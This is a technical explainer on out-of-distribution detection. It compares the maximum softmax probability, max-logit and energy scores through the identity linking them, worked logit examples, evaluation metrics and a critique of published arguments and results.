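# Energy, max-logit and maximum softmax probability scores: how they are related and how they compare

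## The three scores and how they are compared

Out-of-distribution detection identifies inputs that are unlike a machine-learning model's training data. For a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, three of the simplest detectors are the maximum softmax probability, the max-logit score and the energy score. All three use only numbers the classifier already produces when classifying an input. An exact equation connects them, but they can rank the same inputs differently, and which one works best varies across published experiments.

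Suppose a classifier sorts animal photographs into four classes: cat, dog, horse and bird. For each photograph, the network outputs a raw number called a logit for each class. A logit can be any size, positive or negative, and the classifier picks the class with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, a photograph we'll call input A has logits (10, 2, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 22,026, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and their sum is about 22,038. Dividing by that sum gives "cat" a probability of 0.9995 and the other three classes a combined probability of 0.0005.

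The four probabilities add up to one whatever the photograph shows, because the classifier has no option for "none of these". A picture of a car also gets four probabilities, and one of them may well be large. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They attributed this to the exponential, which grows so fast that a small increase in one logit can change the probabilities a lot.

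This matters wherever someone acts on a classifier's answer. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a skin lesion classifier that receives a photograph of some other skin condition, or of skin with no lesion. If the classifier names a lesion with high confidence anyway, the doctor gets no warning. A detector supplies one by computing a score for each input and comparing it with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the system abstains, which means it withholds the classifier's answer and either switches to a cautious fallback or passes the case to a person. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) describes both responses.

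### Formulas, origins and signs

Write z₁, …, zₙ for the logits of one input and *m* for the largest of them. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): exp(*m*) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]
- Max-logit score: *m*
- Energy score: log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)], also known as the log-sum-exp

All of them are post-hoc scores, meaning that anyone can compute them from an already trained network without changing it.

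Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed MSP in the 2016 paper, which also coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues introduced the max-logit score because a classifier with hundreds of classes often spreads its probability over several that look alike, so a familiar image can get a low MSP just because its exact class is hard to determine. Liu, Owens and colleagues introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020). They took the idea from energy-based models, which give each input a single number that is low for observed data and high for everything else.

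Liu and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary classifier already contains such a model. Treat minus each logit as the energy of pairing the input with that class, and a standard formula from physics gives the free energy of the input as a whole: minus the logarithm of the softmax's denominator. Their general version has a temperature *T*, a number that divides every logit before the exponential:

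free energy = −*T* · log[exp(z₁/*T*) + … + exp(zₙ/*T*)]

They recommended *T* = 1, which leaves nothing to tune and makes the energy exactly minus the log-sum-exp of the logits. The formulas in the list above also use *T* = 1.

The sign of the energy score causes confusion because papers define it differently. Liu and colleagues call the free energy the "energy score", but their detector thresholds its negative, so that familiar inputs score higher. *Catalyst* (2026) also negates the free energy, which makes its final score the log-sum-exp. Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration*, use Liu and colleagues' symbol, E(x; f), for the log-sum-exp without the minus sign. Two papers from October 2026 also differ, as the "energy score" in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* is the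 log-sum-exp and the "raw energy score" in *TriScore* is its negative.

Either sign works if the threshold is applied in the matching direction, but the two are easy to confuse. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the formula with the minus sign and then states that unfamiliar inputs usually get the lower free energy. Liu and colleagues claim that, under that formula, they usually get the higher one. From here on, "energy score" means the log-sum-exp and "free energy" means its negative, so a higher value of any of the three scores means a more familiar input. Input A has an energy score of about 10.0005 and a free energy of about −10.0005.

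### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

In-distribution (ID) inputs are of the kind the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs are of another kind. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detection methods, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) call a distribution OOD, roughly, if nearly all of its probability falls where the training distribution has next to none. For image classifiers, they count an image as OOD if its true class is not on the classifier's list. If an animal classifier has "dog" on its list, a car is OOD but a blurry dog is still ID, however little it resembles the training photographs.

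Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the training classes, so they are harder to spot than far-OOD inputs, which plainly differ from them. Zhang and colleagues sort test sets into these two groups by what the pictures show. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, they count CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD because these also show specific objects, such as bottles and apples. They count handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were also drawn from the same larger collection, so a detector can't rely much on differences in image style or quality to tell them apart.

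For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, they found that sorting test sets by meaning no longer worked, because with so many varied classes it is hard to say which other pictures are "close". Instead, they used the label near-OOD for the test sets on which existing detectors did poorly. This is a sensible way to organise a benchmark, but it makes the labels slightly circular. When detectors do worse on ImageNet's near-OOD sets than on its far-OOD sets, it is partly because the sets were labelled by detector performance.

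### AUROC, FPR95 and AUPR

Accuracy is a poor way to compare detectors. If 95 of every 100 test inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 95% accurate without detecting any of the other five. Researchers therefore mostly report AUROC and FPR95, both of which can be computed from a small invented example.

Say a test has twenty ID inputs and four OOD inputs, and the score is MSP. Seventeen of the ID inputs score above 0.90, and the other three score 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40. The OOD inputs score 0.85, 0.70, 0.50 and 0.20.

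AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD input. There are 20 × 4 = 80 pairs to check. Each of the top seventeen ID inputs beats all four OOD inputs, which makes 68 wins. The ID input at 0.80 beats three OOD inputs, the one at 0.60 beats two and the one at 0.40 beats one. That makes 74 wins out of 80, an AUROC of 92.5%. Guessing would give 50% and perfect separation 100%. (The name, "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", refers to a graph of the share of ID inputs accepted against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves. The area under that curve equals the share of winning pairs.)

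FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, and lower is better. Here, accepting nineteen of the twenty ID inputs puts the threshold at 0.60. Two of the four OOD inputs, at 0.85 and 0.70, also pass, so the FPR95 is 50%. AUROC and FPR95 can give different impressions of the same detector. An AUROC above 90% is "excellent" on the rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered and themselves called debatable, yet this detector accepts half of the OOD inputs at an ordinary threshold.

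Replacing every MSP by its logarithm changes the numbers but not their order. The ID input at 0.60 moves to −0.51 and the OOD input at 0.70 moves to −0.36, so the OOD input is still higher. The same 74 pairs are wins, and a threshold of −0.51 accepts exactly the inputs that 0.60 accepted. The lecture slides *AUC as a Rank-Based Metric*, from Introduction to Machine Learning, explain that AUROC depends only on ranks. The same is true of FPR95. Any increasing transformation therefore leaves both metrics unchanged, provided that it is the same for every input. Adding 5 to every score changes neither metric, but adding 5 to some scores and 1 to others may reorder the inputs. Flipping the sign of every score reverses all the pairs and turns an AUROC of 92.5% into 7.5%, so an AUROC far below 50% is a good reason to check which version of "energy" someone has used.

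Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object to this insensitivity to scale and propose a measure that rewards wide gaps between ID and OOD scores. Two detectors can have the same AUROC even if one leaves a wide gap and the other a very narrow one, and a wide gap makes it much easier to choose a threshold that will keep working in use. However, the proposed measure requires scores between 0 and 1, and its value changes when the scores are transformed. MSP already lies in that range, but the max-logit and energy scores do not, so the result of a comparison would depend partly on how they were mapped to it. Measures based on order are therefore fairer for comparing these three scores.

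FPR95 figures from different papers may not be comparable. In the definition above, as in Liu and colleagues' paper, the positives are the ID inputs to be accepted. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positives to be caught, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the invented example, catching at least 95% of the four OOD inputs means catching all four, which requires flagging every input with a score of 0.85 or lower. That wrongly flags three of the twenty ID inputs, or 15%. The same scores therefore give an FPR95 of 50% under the first definition and 15% under the second, while the AUROC is 92.5% under both.

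Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers using each convention, and others that do not state which they use. They list Hendrycks and Gimpel among those that count ID inputs as positive, but Zhang and colleagues cite the same paper as precedent for counting OOD inputs as positive. Hendrycks and Gimpel computed their other measure, AUPR, both ways.

AUPR is the area under a curve of precision against recall. With ID inputs as positives, precision is the share of accepted inputs that are ID, and recall is the share of ID inputs that are accepted. AUPR depends heavily on the proportion of ID inputs in the test set. In the example, twenty of the twenty-four inputs are ID, so a detector that guesses at random gets an AUPR of about 83%. With OOD inputs as positives, it gets about 17%. A high AUPR is hard to interpret without the random detector's value, so Hendrycks and Gimpel printed that value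 beside each of their results.

### Three inputs on which the scores disagree

Comparing input A with two more inputs to the four-class classifier shows that the choice of score matters. Input B has four equal logits, so the classifier has no preference among its classes. Input C has one logit of 5 and three of 0.

| Input | Logits | Max-logit score | Energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 2, 1, 0) | 10 | 10.0005 | 0.9995 |
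| B | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 5.386 | 0.25 |
| C | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5.020 | 0.980 |

Input A ranks first on all three scores. The max-logit score and MSP rank C above B, but the energy score ranks B above C. A detector that accepts energy scores above 5.2 would accept B and abstain on C, while one that accepts max logits above 4.5, or an MSP above 0.5, would accept C and abstain on B. An increasing transformation preserves the order of inputs, so the energy score is not an increasing transformation of either of the other scores.

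## The identity and what it says about rankings

Even so, any two of the three scores determine the third. To see this, take the logarithm of both sides of the definition of MSP. The logarithm of a fraction is the logarithm of the top minus the logarithm of the bottom:

log MSP = log exp(*m*) − log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ)]

The logarithm undoes the exponential in the first term, which leaves the largest logit. The second term is the energy score. Therefore:

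log MSP = max-logit score − energy score

Equivalently, log MSP is the max-logit score plus the free energy, as Liu and colleagues write it. Log MSP ranks inputs exactly as MSP does, so it can replace MSP in any question about rankings.

The equation holds for all three example inputs. For A, 10 − 10.0005 = −0.0005, which is the logarithm of 0.9995. For B, 4 − 5.386 = −1.386, the logarithm of 0.25. For C, 5 − 5.020 = −0.020, the logarithm of 0.980.

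Liu and colleagues reach the same result by dividing the numerator and denominator of MSP by exp(*m*), which amounts to subtracting the largest logit from every logit. Input C becomes (0, −5, −5, −5), and the free energy of these shifted logits is −0.020, which is again log MSP. The sign is easy to get wrong, because with the shifted logits a high free energy means a high MSP.

The equation can be rearranged in two useful ways:

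- max-logit score = energy score + log MSP
- energy score = max-logit score − log MSP

With a temperature *T* other than 1, the first of these becomes max-logit score = energy score + *T* · log MSP, provided the energy score and MSP use the same *T*.

### A probabilistic reading

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, gave the terms of this equation a meaning in probability. They read the exponential of a logit as an unnormalised joint probability, that is, a score for this input and this class occurring together. Adding up the exponentials over all classes gives a score for the input alone. The ordinary rule for joint probabilities then says:

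log joint score = log input score + log class probability

Each logit can be read as the log joint density of the input and a class, up to a constant. For the class that the classifier picks, this is the max-logit score, which is the sum of the energy score (the log-density of the input, up to the same constant) and log MSP (the log probability of the class given the input). On this reading, the energy score measures how common the input is, MSP measures how clear its class is, and the max-logit score combines the two. However, ordinary training does not make the energy score a true log-density, because the usual loss depends only on the class probabilities.

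A similar product appears in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022), which considers a classifier with an extra class for outliers. If the classifier is trained perfectly, its highest probability for a familiar class is the probability that the input is ID times the probability of that class given that the input is ID. Both factors are at most 1, so the product is high only if both are high. The max-logit score is less strict because the input score has no upper limit. For example, an input with logits (14, 14, 14, 14) has a higher max-logit score than A, even though the classifier has no preference among its classes.

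### Adding a common level

Suppose we add 1 to each of input C's logits, giving (6, 1, 1, 1). This multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the softmax by *e*, so the factor cancels and MSP is still 0.980. The max-logit score rises from 5 to 6 and the energy score from 5.020 to 6.020. B's energy score is 5.386, so the energy score ranks B above C before the change and C above B after it, although C's class probabilities have not changed.

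Adding a constant *c* to all of an input's logits leaves MSP unchanged and shifts the max-logit and energy scores by *c*. *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) describes this as an extra degree of freedom in the softmax, since the constant can be different for each input. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) explain that the max-logit ranking stays the same if the constant is the same for every input, but may change if it varies between inputs. They also point out that the usual loss, cross-entropy, is computed from the softmax outputs, so training may leave the logits with an arbitrary offset.

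*Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (Elflein, 2021) draws a stronger conclusion from the same fact. Multiplying the exponentials of all the logits by one factor doesn't change the class probabilities, so the paper calls the sum of the exponentials, whose logarithm is the energy score, "meaningless under cross-entropy training". This seems too strong. The loss doesn't fix the logits' common level, but the network still computes it from the input, using the same weights that produce the differences between logits. The level could well vary with how familiar the input is, although it isn't guaranteed to.

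### What two scores imply about the third

Because the max-logit score is the energy score plus log MSP, the difference between two inputs' max logits is the sum of the differences in the other two:

difference in max-logit score = difference in energy score + difference in log MSP

Whenever energy and MSP rank two inputs in the same order, max-logit ranks them in that order too. If both rank input 1 above input 2, both terms on the right are positive, so their sum is positive and max-logit also ranks input 1 above input 2.

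When the energy score and log MSP rank two inputs differently, max-logit gives the same ranking as the score with the larger difference between them. For example, the energy score is 0.366 higher for B than for C, while log MSP is 1.366 higher for C. The max logit is the sum of the two scores, so it is 1 higher for C.

Ignoring ties, this means that max-logit's AUROC, the share of pairs it ranks correctly, is at least the share that both energy and MSP rank correctly, and at most one minus the share that both rank incorrectly. Suppose that energy and MSP both rank 80% of the pairs correctly, that only energy ranks another 8% correctly, that only MSP ranks another 6% correctly, and that both rank the last 6% incorrectly. Energy's AUROC is then 88% and MSP's is 86%. Max-logit must rank the first 80% correctly and the last 6% incorrectly, but it may rank any share of the remaining 14% correctly,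 so its AUROC is between 80% and 94%.

One might expect max-logit's AUROC to lie between the other two, since it is a sum of their ingredients. It needn't. Add a fourth input, D, to the earlier examples:

| Input | Logits | Max-logit score | Energy score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | (4, 4, 4, 4) | 4 | 5.386 | 0.25 |
| C | (5, 0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5.020 | 0.980 |
| D | (2, −5, −5, −5) | 2 | 2.003 | 0.997 |

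If C is ID and B and D are OOD, energy correctly ranks C above D but wrongly ranks it below B. MSP does the opposite, so both have an AUROC of 50%. Max-logit ranks C above both and has an AUROC of 100%. On each pair, either energy or MSP is wrong by a small margin and the other is right by a wide one, so the sum in the identity gives the correct order. If C is instead OOD and B and D are ID, energy and MSP still have an AUROC of 50%, but max-logit's falls to zero.

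Real results fall outside the range too, though by much less. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a ResNet-50, a common image-classification network, on CIFAR-10 and tested it with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set. The AUROC was 87.19% for MSP, 86.36% for energy and 86.31% for max-logit, which came last. They also tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text, with ImageNet as the familiar data and a set of unfamiliar objects called NINCO. There max-logit came first, with 74.35% against 73.59% for softmax confidence and 72.04% for energy. (The softmax score in the CLIP test has an adjustable temperature, so the limits above strictly apply only if the energy score used the same one.)

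The limits don't apply to FPR95, which depends on where each score's threshold falls and can't be calculated from the share of winning pairs.

### Inputs with dispersed probability

The identity can also be rearranged as energy = max-logit − log MSP. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so energy is never lower than max-logit. The difference is largest when the probability is spread over many classes. It is 1.386 for B, 0.020 for C and 0.0005 for A. The number of classes and the gaps between logits determine how large the difference can get and when it matters.

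Whether the addition helps depends on which inputs are dispersed. If B is a blurry photograph of a dog and C is a car that looks like a cat, B should score higher, so energy orders the pair correctly and max-logit does not. If B is the car and C is a clear photograph of a cat, energy makes a mistake that max-logit avoids.

Both situations are plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues, who were concerned about familiar images that resemble several classes, noted that the number of classes doesn't affect the max logit because it is unnormalised. If the classifier gains a fifth class on which B also has a logit of 4, B's max-logit score remains 4, its MSP drops from 0.25 to 0.20, and its energy score rises from 5.386 to 5.609. The drop in the logarithm of MSP equals the rise in the energy score.

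Liang and colleagues found the opposite in the CLIP models they examined. OOD images tended to have lower maximum logits than ID images but higher logits for the other classes, which makes their probabilities flatter. The energy score then adds more to the maximum logit for OOD images than for ID images, which narrows the gap between them. Shijo and colleagues found that high logits for the other classes should count as evidence that an input is ID in some networks and OOD in others.

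### The argument that MSP is biased

Liu and colleagues argue that the identity makes MSP a "biased scoring function" that is unsuitable for OOD detection.

The best version of the argument goes like this. Familiar inputs tend to have high max logits and high energy scores, so each of these is evidence that an input is familiar. But log MSP is one minus the other. It takes two signals that point the same way and subtracts them, so much of what they have in common cancels. *ETran* (2023) puts this in terms of the probability density p(x) that the logits define on Grathwohl and colleagues' reading:

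log MSP = −log p(x) + (max-logit score − log *Z*)

Here *Z* is a constant that makes the density integrate to one. The density enters with a minus sign, so if two inputs have the same max logit, MSP is higher for the one with the lower density. The term in brackets does not reliably correct this, because it varies from input to input. Elflein restates much the same argument. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) makes the related point, without densities, that the softmax turns absolute differences into relative ones, which loses information when we compare inputs.

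Liu and colleagues also explain why familiar inputs should have high energy scores in the first place. Training raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and the energy score mostly follows the largest logit. We can check this with a simplified calculation in which a small training step acts directly on the logits (real training changes the network's weights). If the class probabilities are p₁, …, pₙ, the step changes the energy score in proportion to

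p(correct class) − (p₁² + … + pₙ²)

When the correct class has the highest probability, this is never negative. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.7 − 0.52 = 0.18 if the first class is correct. If one of the others is correct, it is 0.1 − 0.52 = −0.42, and the energy score falls. So the explanation holds for training inputs that the classifier already gets right, but it doesn't cover OOD inputs. A change in weights that raises the logits of dogs might raise those of wolves nearly as much.

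Liu and colleagues illustrate the argument with two images given to a network trained on CIFAR-10, one from CIFAR-10 and the other of a house number. Their MSPs are 1.0 and 0.99, while their energy scores are 11.19 and 7.11. By the identity, their max logits must be about 11.19 and 7.10, so max-logit separates them just as well as energy does. But MSP also puts the two images in the right order, and AUROC depends only on order, so all three scores do equally well on this pair. The example shows that energy can leave a wider gap than MSP, but it would take many more pairs to show that energy ranks better.

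### Testing the argument

The identity alone doesn't determine which score is the better detector. If all ID inputs have the logits of B and all OOD inputs have those of C, energy has an AUROC of 100% and MSP has an AUROC of 0%. Swapping the two groups swaps these results, although the identity holds in both cases. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove more generally that two scores have equal AUROCs for every choice of ID and OOD distributions only if one is a strictly increasing transformation of the other.

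*Disentangling Confidence Score Distribution for Out-of-Domain Intent Detection with Energy-Based Learning* (2022) presents the identity as a "theoretical proof" that energy outperforms softmax confidence. The proof consists of the derivation above and the remark that the max-logit term holds back the energy score. These describe how the scores differ, but they aren't enough to determine which one better separates a given pair of datasets.

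Liu and colleagues add the premise that familiar inputs tend to have higher max logits and higher energy scores, but the conclusion still doesn't follow. Subtracting one useful signal from another can remove noise as well as information. If the common level changes for reasons unrelated to familiarity, such as the contrast of a photograph, max-logit and energy change with it. MSP does not, so it might be the better detector.

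The appeal to probability density has its own difficulties. Morteza and Li (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection*, show that a classifier can have perfect class probabilities and an energy score that doesn't follow the density. (Li is also one of the authors of the paper that introduced the energy score.) Their argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Let each input be a single number *x*, with two equally common classes spread around 2 and −2 in bell curves of variance 1. One set of logits that gives the correct class probabilities is

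−(*x* − 2)²/2 and −(*x* + 2)²/2

With these logits, the energy score equals the log-density plus a constant. A simple linear classifier would instead use 2*x* − 2 and −2*x* − 2. Both logits differ from those in the first set by the same amount, *x*²/2, so the class probabilities are identical.

The input *x* = 2 is at the centre of a class, while at *x* = 6 the density is about 3,000 times lower. The first set of logits gives them energy scores of about 0 and −8, which is the right order. The second gives about 2 and 10, so the outlier is scored as far more familiar than the typical input. MSP also ranks *x* = 6 higher, because it gets closer to 1 the further *x* is from the other class. In this example, the common level determines whether energy ranks the two inputs correctly, but the loss is the same for both sets of logits.

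Morteza and Li therefore proposed a version of the energy score that replaces the logits with distances from the class averages inside the network. If each class forms a bell-shaped cluster there, as they assume, this version does follow the density. In their tests, the better theoretical match with density did not reliably improve results, since the FPR95 fell from 73.60% to 57.03% on CIFAR-100 but rose from 33.01% to 37.21% on CIFAR-10.

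Density may not be the right target for OOD detection. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by their true density is equivalent to using a perfect discriminator between ID inputs and uniform noise. Telling photographs from noise is a rather different task from telling cats and dogs from wolves. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that density estimates from deep generative models have been unreliable for OOD detection.

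Grathwohl and colleagues' experiments give a more direct comparison. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier so that the log-sum-exp of its logits would model the density of the images, in addition to training its class probabilities. If following the density were what mattered most, the log-density should have beaten MSP in this network. These are the AUROCs they reported:

| OOD set | Log-density | MSP |
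|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 67% | 89% |
| Interpolated CIFAR-10 images | 65% | 75% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67% | 87% |
| Celebrity faces | 75% | 79% |

MSP was better on all four, which counts against the idea that MSP must be worse because it isn't aligned with the density. This doesn't show that MSP is better in general, because the training method only approximates the density and the network isn't an ordinary classifier.

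### Does the common level separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs?

MSP does discard the common level, as the argument says, but this hurts only if the level is informative. One measure of the level is the average of an input's logits, which may vary less than the algebra allows. Cattelan and Silva found that most of the 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers they studied had average logits close to zero over the test images. An average over many images could hide variation between them, but setting each image's average logit to zero also made little difference to the confidence score they were testing, except in a few models whose logits were well away from zero.

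Even if every input had an average logit of zero, max-logit and MSP could still rank inputs differently. For example, max-logit is higher for the logits (5, 5, −5, −5) than for (3, −1, −1, −1), at 5 versus 3, but MSP is lower, at 0.50 versus 0.95. Because softmax exponentiates the logits, MSP depends mostly on the classes whose logits are closest to the largest one, whereas max-logit here reflects the largest logit's average distance from all the others. So when max-logit or energy beats MSP in an experiment, the reason isn't necessarily that MSP discards the average logit.

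Liang and colleagues found that the average logits of ID and OOD inputs were often similar and that the gaps between logits were more informative. They proposed a score called LogitGap, the average difference between the largest logit and the others. A common level cancels out of every difference, so LogitGap ignores it just as MSP does. When the average runs over all *n* classes, LogitGap has a simple relation to the max-logit score:

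LogitGap = *n*/(*n* − 1) · (max-logit score − average logit)

It is therefore max-logit with the level removed, apart from a constant factor. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, its FPR95 averaged 34.91% over six OOD sets, compared with 37.17% for MSP, 48.23% for max-logit and 48.25% for energy. The AUROCs were much closer, between 89.83% and 90.62%. The score's inventors ran this test, and their refined version averages over only the highest logits, so the gain over max-logit may not come entirely from removing the level. Still, this score and MSP, which both ignore the level, had clearly lower FPR95s than max-logit and energy.

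The level may also reflect the classes and not just the input. *TriScore* points out that some logits may be generally high or low across familiar inputs, and that the raw energy score mixes this bias with evidence about the particular input. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit, estimated from ID data, before computing the energy.

Keeping the level of the logits does no visible harm on some OOD sets. When Liang and colleagues used handwritten digits as the OOD set for the same CIFAR-10 network, energy had the highest AUROC at 94.32%, followed by max-logit at 94.15%, LogitGap at 93.44% and MSP at 92.63%.

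## When energy and max-logit nearly coincide

In Liang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the average FPR95s of energy and max-logit differed by only 0.02 percentage points. The identity explains how the two scores can be this close and when they will differ more.

Since the energy score is the max-logit score minus log MSP, it is higher than the max logit by exactly −log MSP. With *n* classes, MSP is at most 1 and at least 1/*n*, because the largest of *n* probabilities can't be smaller than their average. The difference therefore lies between 0 and log *n*:

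max-logit score ≤ energy score ≤ max-logit score + log *n*

The upper limit applies when all the logits are equal, as they are for input B. These are some values in between:

| MSP | Energy score minus max-logit score |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 |

Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give these limits as the reason the two scores behave alike. On their own, the limits are a fairly weak reason, because with a thousand classes they allow the scores to differ by as much as 6.91, which may be more than the typical difference between a familiar and an unfamiliar input. They do guarantee that max-logit ranks two inputs in the same order as energy does if the inputs' energy scores differ by more than log *n*.

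Even if the two scores differ by a large amount, they rank inputs identically as long as the difference is the same for every input. For example, if every input had an MSP of 0.1, each energy score would be 2.30 above the max logit. The rankings can diverge only if −log MSP varies from input to input, and the simplest way for it to stay nearly constant is for every MSP to be close to 1.

### How far the largest logit must lead

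To see when MSP is close to 1, divide the sum of exponentials by the largest of them, exp(*m*). The largest logit then contributes 1 and every other logit contributes exp(−gap), where the gap is its distance below the largest. This gives an exact formula, which Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2019), in *Accurate Computation of the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, also use to compute the log-sum-exp:

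energy score − max-logit score = log[1 + sum of exp(−gap) over the other classes]

Suppose the largest logit leads all the others by the same gap *g*. There are *n* − 1 other classes, so the difference is

log[1 + (*n* − 1) · exp(−*g*)]

| Classes | Gap | Energy score minus max-logit score | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

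Energy and max-logit nearly coincide when the largest exponential is much larger than the sum of the others, not just larger than each one. If the largest logit is 5 above each of the others, each of the other exponentials is 0.7% of the largest. Nine of them add up to about 6% of the largest, but 999 of them add up to 6.7 times the largest.

The largest logit and the others combined contribute equally when *g* = log(*n* − 1), which is 2.2 for ten classes and 6.9 for a thousand. MSP is then 0.5, and energy and max-logit differ by 0.69. Each unit added to the gap divides the others' combined contribution by about 2.7, so adding three units reduces the difference to about 0.05. That requires a gap of about 5.2 with ten classes and 9.9 with a thousand.

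In real networks, the gaps vary. If *g* is the gap to the second-largest logit, the formula above gives the largest possible difference. The smallest is about log[1 + exp(−*g*)], when the remaining logits are too low to contribute. With a thousand classes and a gap of 5, the difference can range from 0.007 to 2.05, depending on the other 998 logits.

Cattelan and Silva found that, for EfficientNet-B3 on ImageNet, the exponentials of the logits ranked 100th or lower added up to about twice the exponential of the second-highest logit. Each of these classes is an unlikely prediction, but together they affect MSP and energy more than the runner-up does. Max-logit ignores these low logits, which may not carry useful information. Cattelan and Silva describe the smallest logits as the least reliable, and Liang and colleagues found that the lowest-ranked logits overlap heavily between ID and OOD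 inputs.

The two scores can also differ in models that match images with text, which often have no dominant logit. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (Jung, Dipnall and colleagues, 2024) reports an average far-OOD AUROC of 96.92% for max-logit and 94.97% for energy.

### When the two scores rank a pair differently

Suppose input 1 has a higher max logit than input 2. Energy adds −log MSP to each, so it reverses the order only if it adds enough extra to input 2 to make up for input 1's lead:

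(−log MSP of input 2) − (−log MSP of input 1) > (max logit of input 1) − (max logit of input 2)

This happens with inputs B and C, where B gains 1.366 and C leads by only 1. If C's largest logit were 5.5 instead of 5, C would lead by 1.5 and B would gain only 1.374, so both scores would rank C first.

When energy reverses the max-logit order of two inputs, the one that moves up always has the lower MSP. If both inputs have an MSP of at least 0.99, energy exceeds the max logit by at most 0.01 for each, so it can reverse their order only if their max logits are within 0.01 of each other. If both have an MSP of at least 0.5, the limit is 0.69.

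Energy and max-logit can rank inputs differently even when all the ID inputs have high MSPs. If those MSPs are close to 1 but a typical OOD input has an MSP of 0.3, the energy score exceeds the max logit by almost nothing for the ID inputs and by 1.20 for the OOD input. The effect on AUROC depends on how many ID–OOD pairs have max logits close enough for this difference to reverse their order. The two AUROCs can't differ by more than the share of ID–OOD pairs that the scores order differently. Reversals in opposite directions cancel out, so similar AUROCs don't prove that the rankings are similar.

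In the example that Liu and colleagues use to argue for energy, the energy scores of the CIFAR-10 image and the house number differ by 4.08. The classifier has ten classes, and 4.08 is more than log 10 (2.30), so max-logit must rank the two images in the same order whatever their MSPs are.

The example therefore supports keeping the scale of the logits, which the softmax discards, but it gives no reason to prefer energy to max-logit. The same is true of their argument about training, which relies on the energy score following the largest logit.

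### What the temperature changes

The temperature *T* controls how close energy is to max-logit. Liu and colleagues' general formula, with the sign reversed, is *T* times the log-sum-exp of the logits divided by *T*. Taking out the largest logit as before gives

energy score = *m* + *T* · log[1 + sum of exp(−gap/*T*) over the other classes]

The expression in square brackets is between 1 and *n*, so the second term is between 0 and *T* · log *n*. As *T* approaches 0, this term approaches 0 and the energy score approaches the max logit. For example, at *T* = 0.5, input B has an energy score of 4.69 and input C has one of 5.00, so energy ranks C first, as max-logit does. At *T* = 1, energy ranks B first.

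At high temperatures, energy approaches a different score. When *z*/*T* is small, exp(*z*/*T*) is approximately 1 + *z*/*T*. Adding this up over all *n* classes gives *n* · (1 + average logit/*T*). The logarithm of that is approximately log *n* + average logit/*T*, and multiplying by *T* gives

energy score ≈ *T* · log *n* + average logit

The first term is the same for every input, so at a high enough temperature energy ranks inputs by their average logit, as long as the averages differ. Input A, the confident "cat", has an average logit of 3.25, while B, on which the classifier has no preference, has an average of 4. At *T* = 1, A's energy score is 4.6 higher than B's. At *T* = 100, B oddly ranks as more familiar, with a score of 142.63 to A's 141.96.

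Liu and colleagues tested temperatures from 1 to 1,000 on a CIFAR-10 network and found that FPR95 got worse as the temperature rose. They explain that a high temperature makes the predictions more uniform and the energy scores harder to tell apart. However, FPR95 depends only on the order of the scores, so moving them closer together wouldn't change it unless their order also changed. The order may change because energy moves towards the average logit, as the limit above shows, and Liang and colleagues found that ID and OOD inputs often have similar average logits.

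This experiment supports *T* = 1 over higher temperatures. It doesn't include temperatures below 1, which would bring energy closer to max-logit, so it doesn't show whether *T* = 1 is better than lower temperatures.

Temperature has no effect on the max-logit ranking, as Cattelan and Silva point out, because it divides every input's largest logit by the same number. It does change the MSP ranking. With a temperature, MSP is

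1 / [1 + sum of exp(−gap/*T*) over the other classes]

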